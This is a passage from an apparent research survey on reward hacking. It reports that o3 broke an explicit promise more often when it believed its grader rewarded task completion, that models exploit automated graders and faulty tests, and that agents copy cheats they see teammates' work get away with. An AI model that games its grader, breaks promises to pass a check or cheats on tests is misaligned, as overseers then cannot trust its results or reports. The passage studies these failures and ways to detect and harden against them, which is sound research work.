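No statistical assumption about the rewards can replace keeping some feedback out of the agent's reach. The theorem on decoupled feedback requires most sources to be intact, and an agent that can alter every source can leave none intact. Engineering can still help a good deal. The survey reports that 13 leading models exploited a set of automated graders for tool-using agents at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

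### Learners that model their grader

A policy can acquire a habit such as writing "python" without representing the grader. But a model that reasons about what its grader rewards could deliberately look for weaknesses, including in graders it has never encountered. The risk from such a model would be hard to predict from how often a particular trigger appeared before training.

Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. As in the problem of the mirrored worlds, two explanations fit the same data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the explanations by changing what the model believed. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task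 and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
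|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early ones did, on matters such as quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied. Preferences attributed to other parties had a roughly constant influence. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit faulty tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

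The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Such differences may come from the variety of the training tasks. Attending to the grader helps in many environments, whereas a trick that works with one checker is useful only there. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

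If that is right, adding more kinds of task and checker dilutes the effect of any single blind spot but also strengthens the one habit that could exploit them all. Developers might be able to watch for this early. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model over 20 training updates and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, though the size of the change varied.

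### Cheating that spreads between agents

Theorems about a single learner also assume that its tampering share depends on its own policy and training. But agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another's work without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

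A teammate's cheat still influenced other agents after an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of them cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems where the record of earlier work was empty. Of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on these problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. An audit that leaves rejected work where other agents can read it may therefore lower one agent's reward for tampering while showing the others how to tamper.

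However, in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Vaid found that 33% of agents cheated with no example to copy, but those agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Mawer attributes the difference to the rules for accepting work, not to the presence of a cheat in the code. Mawer's test covered one agent and one planted hack, so it mainly shows that exposure alone does not always spread cheating.
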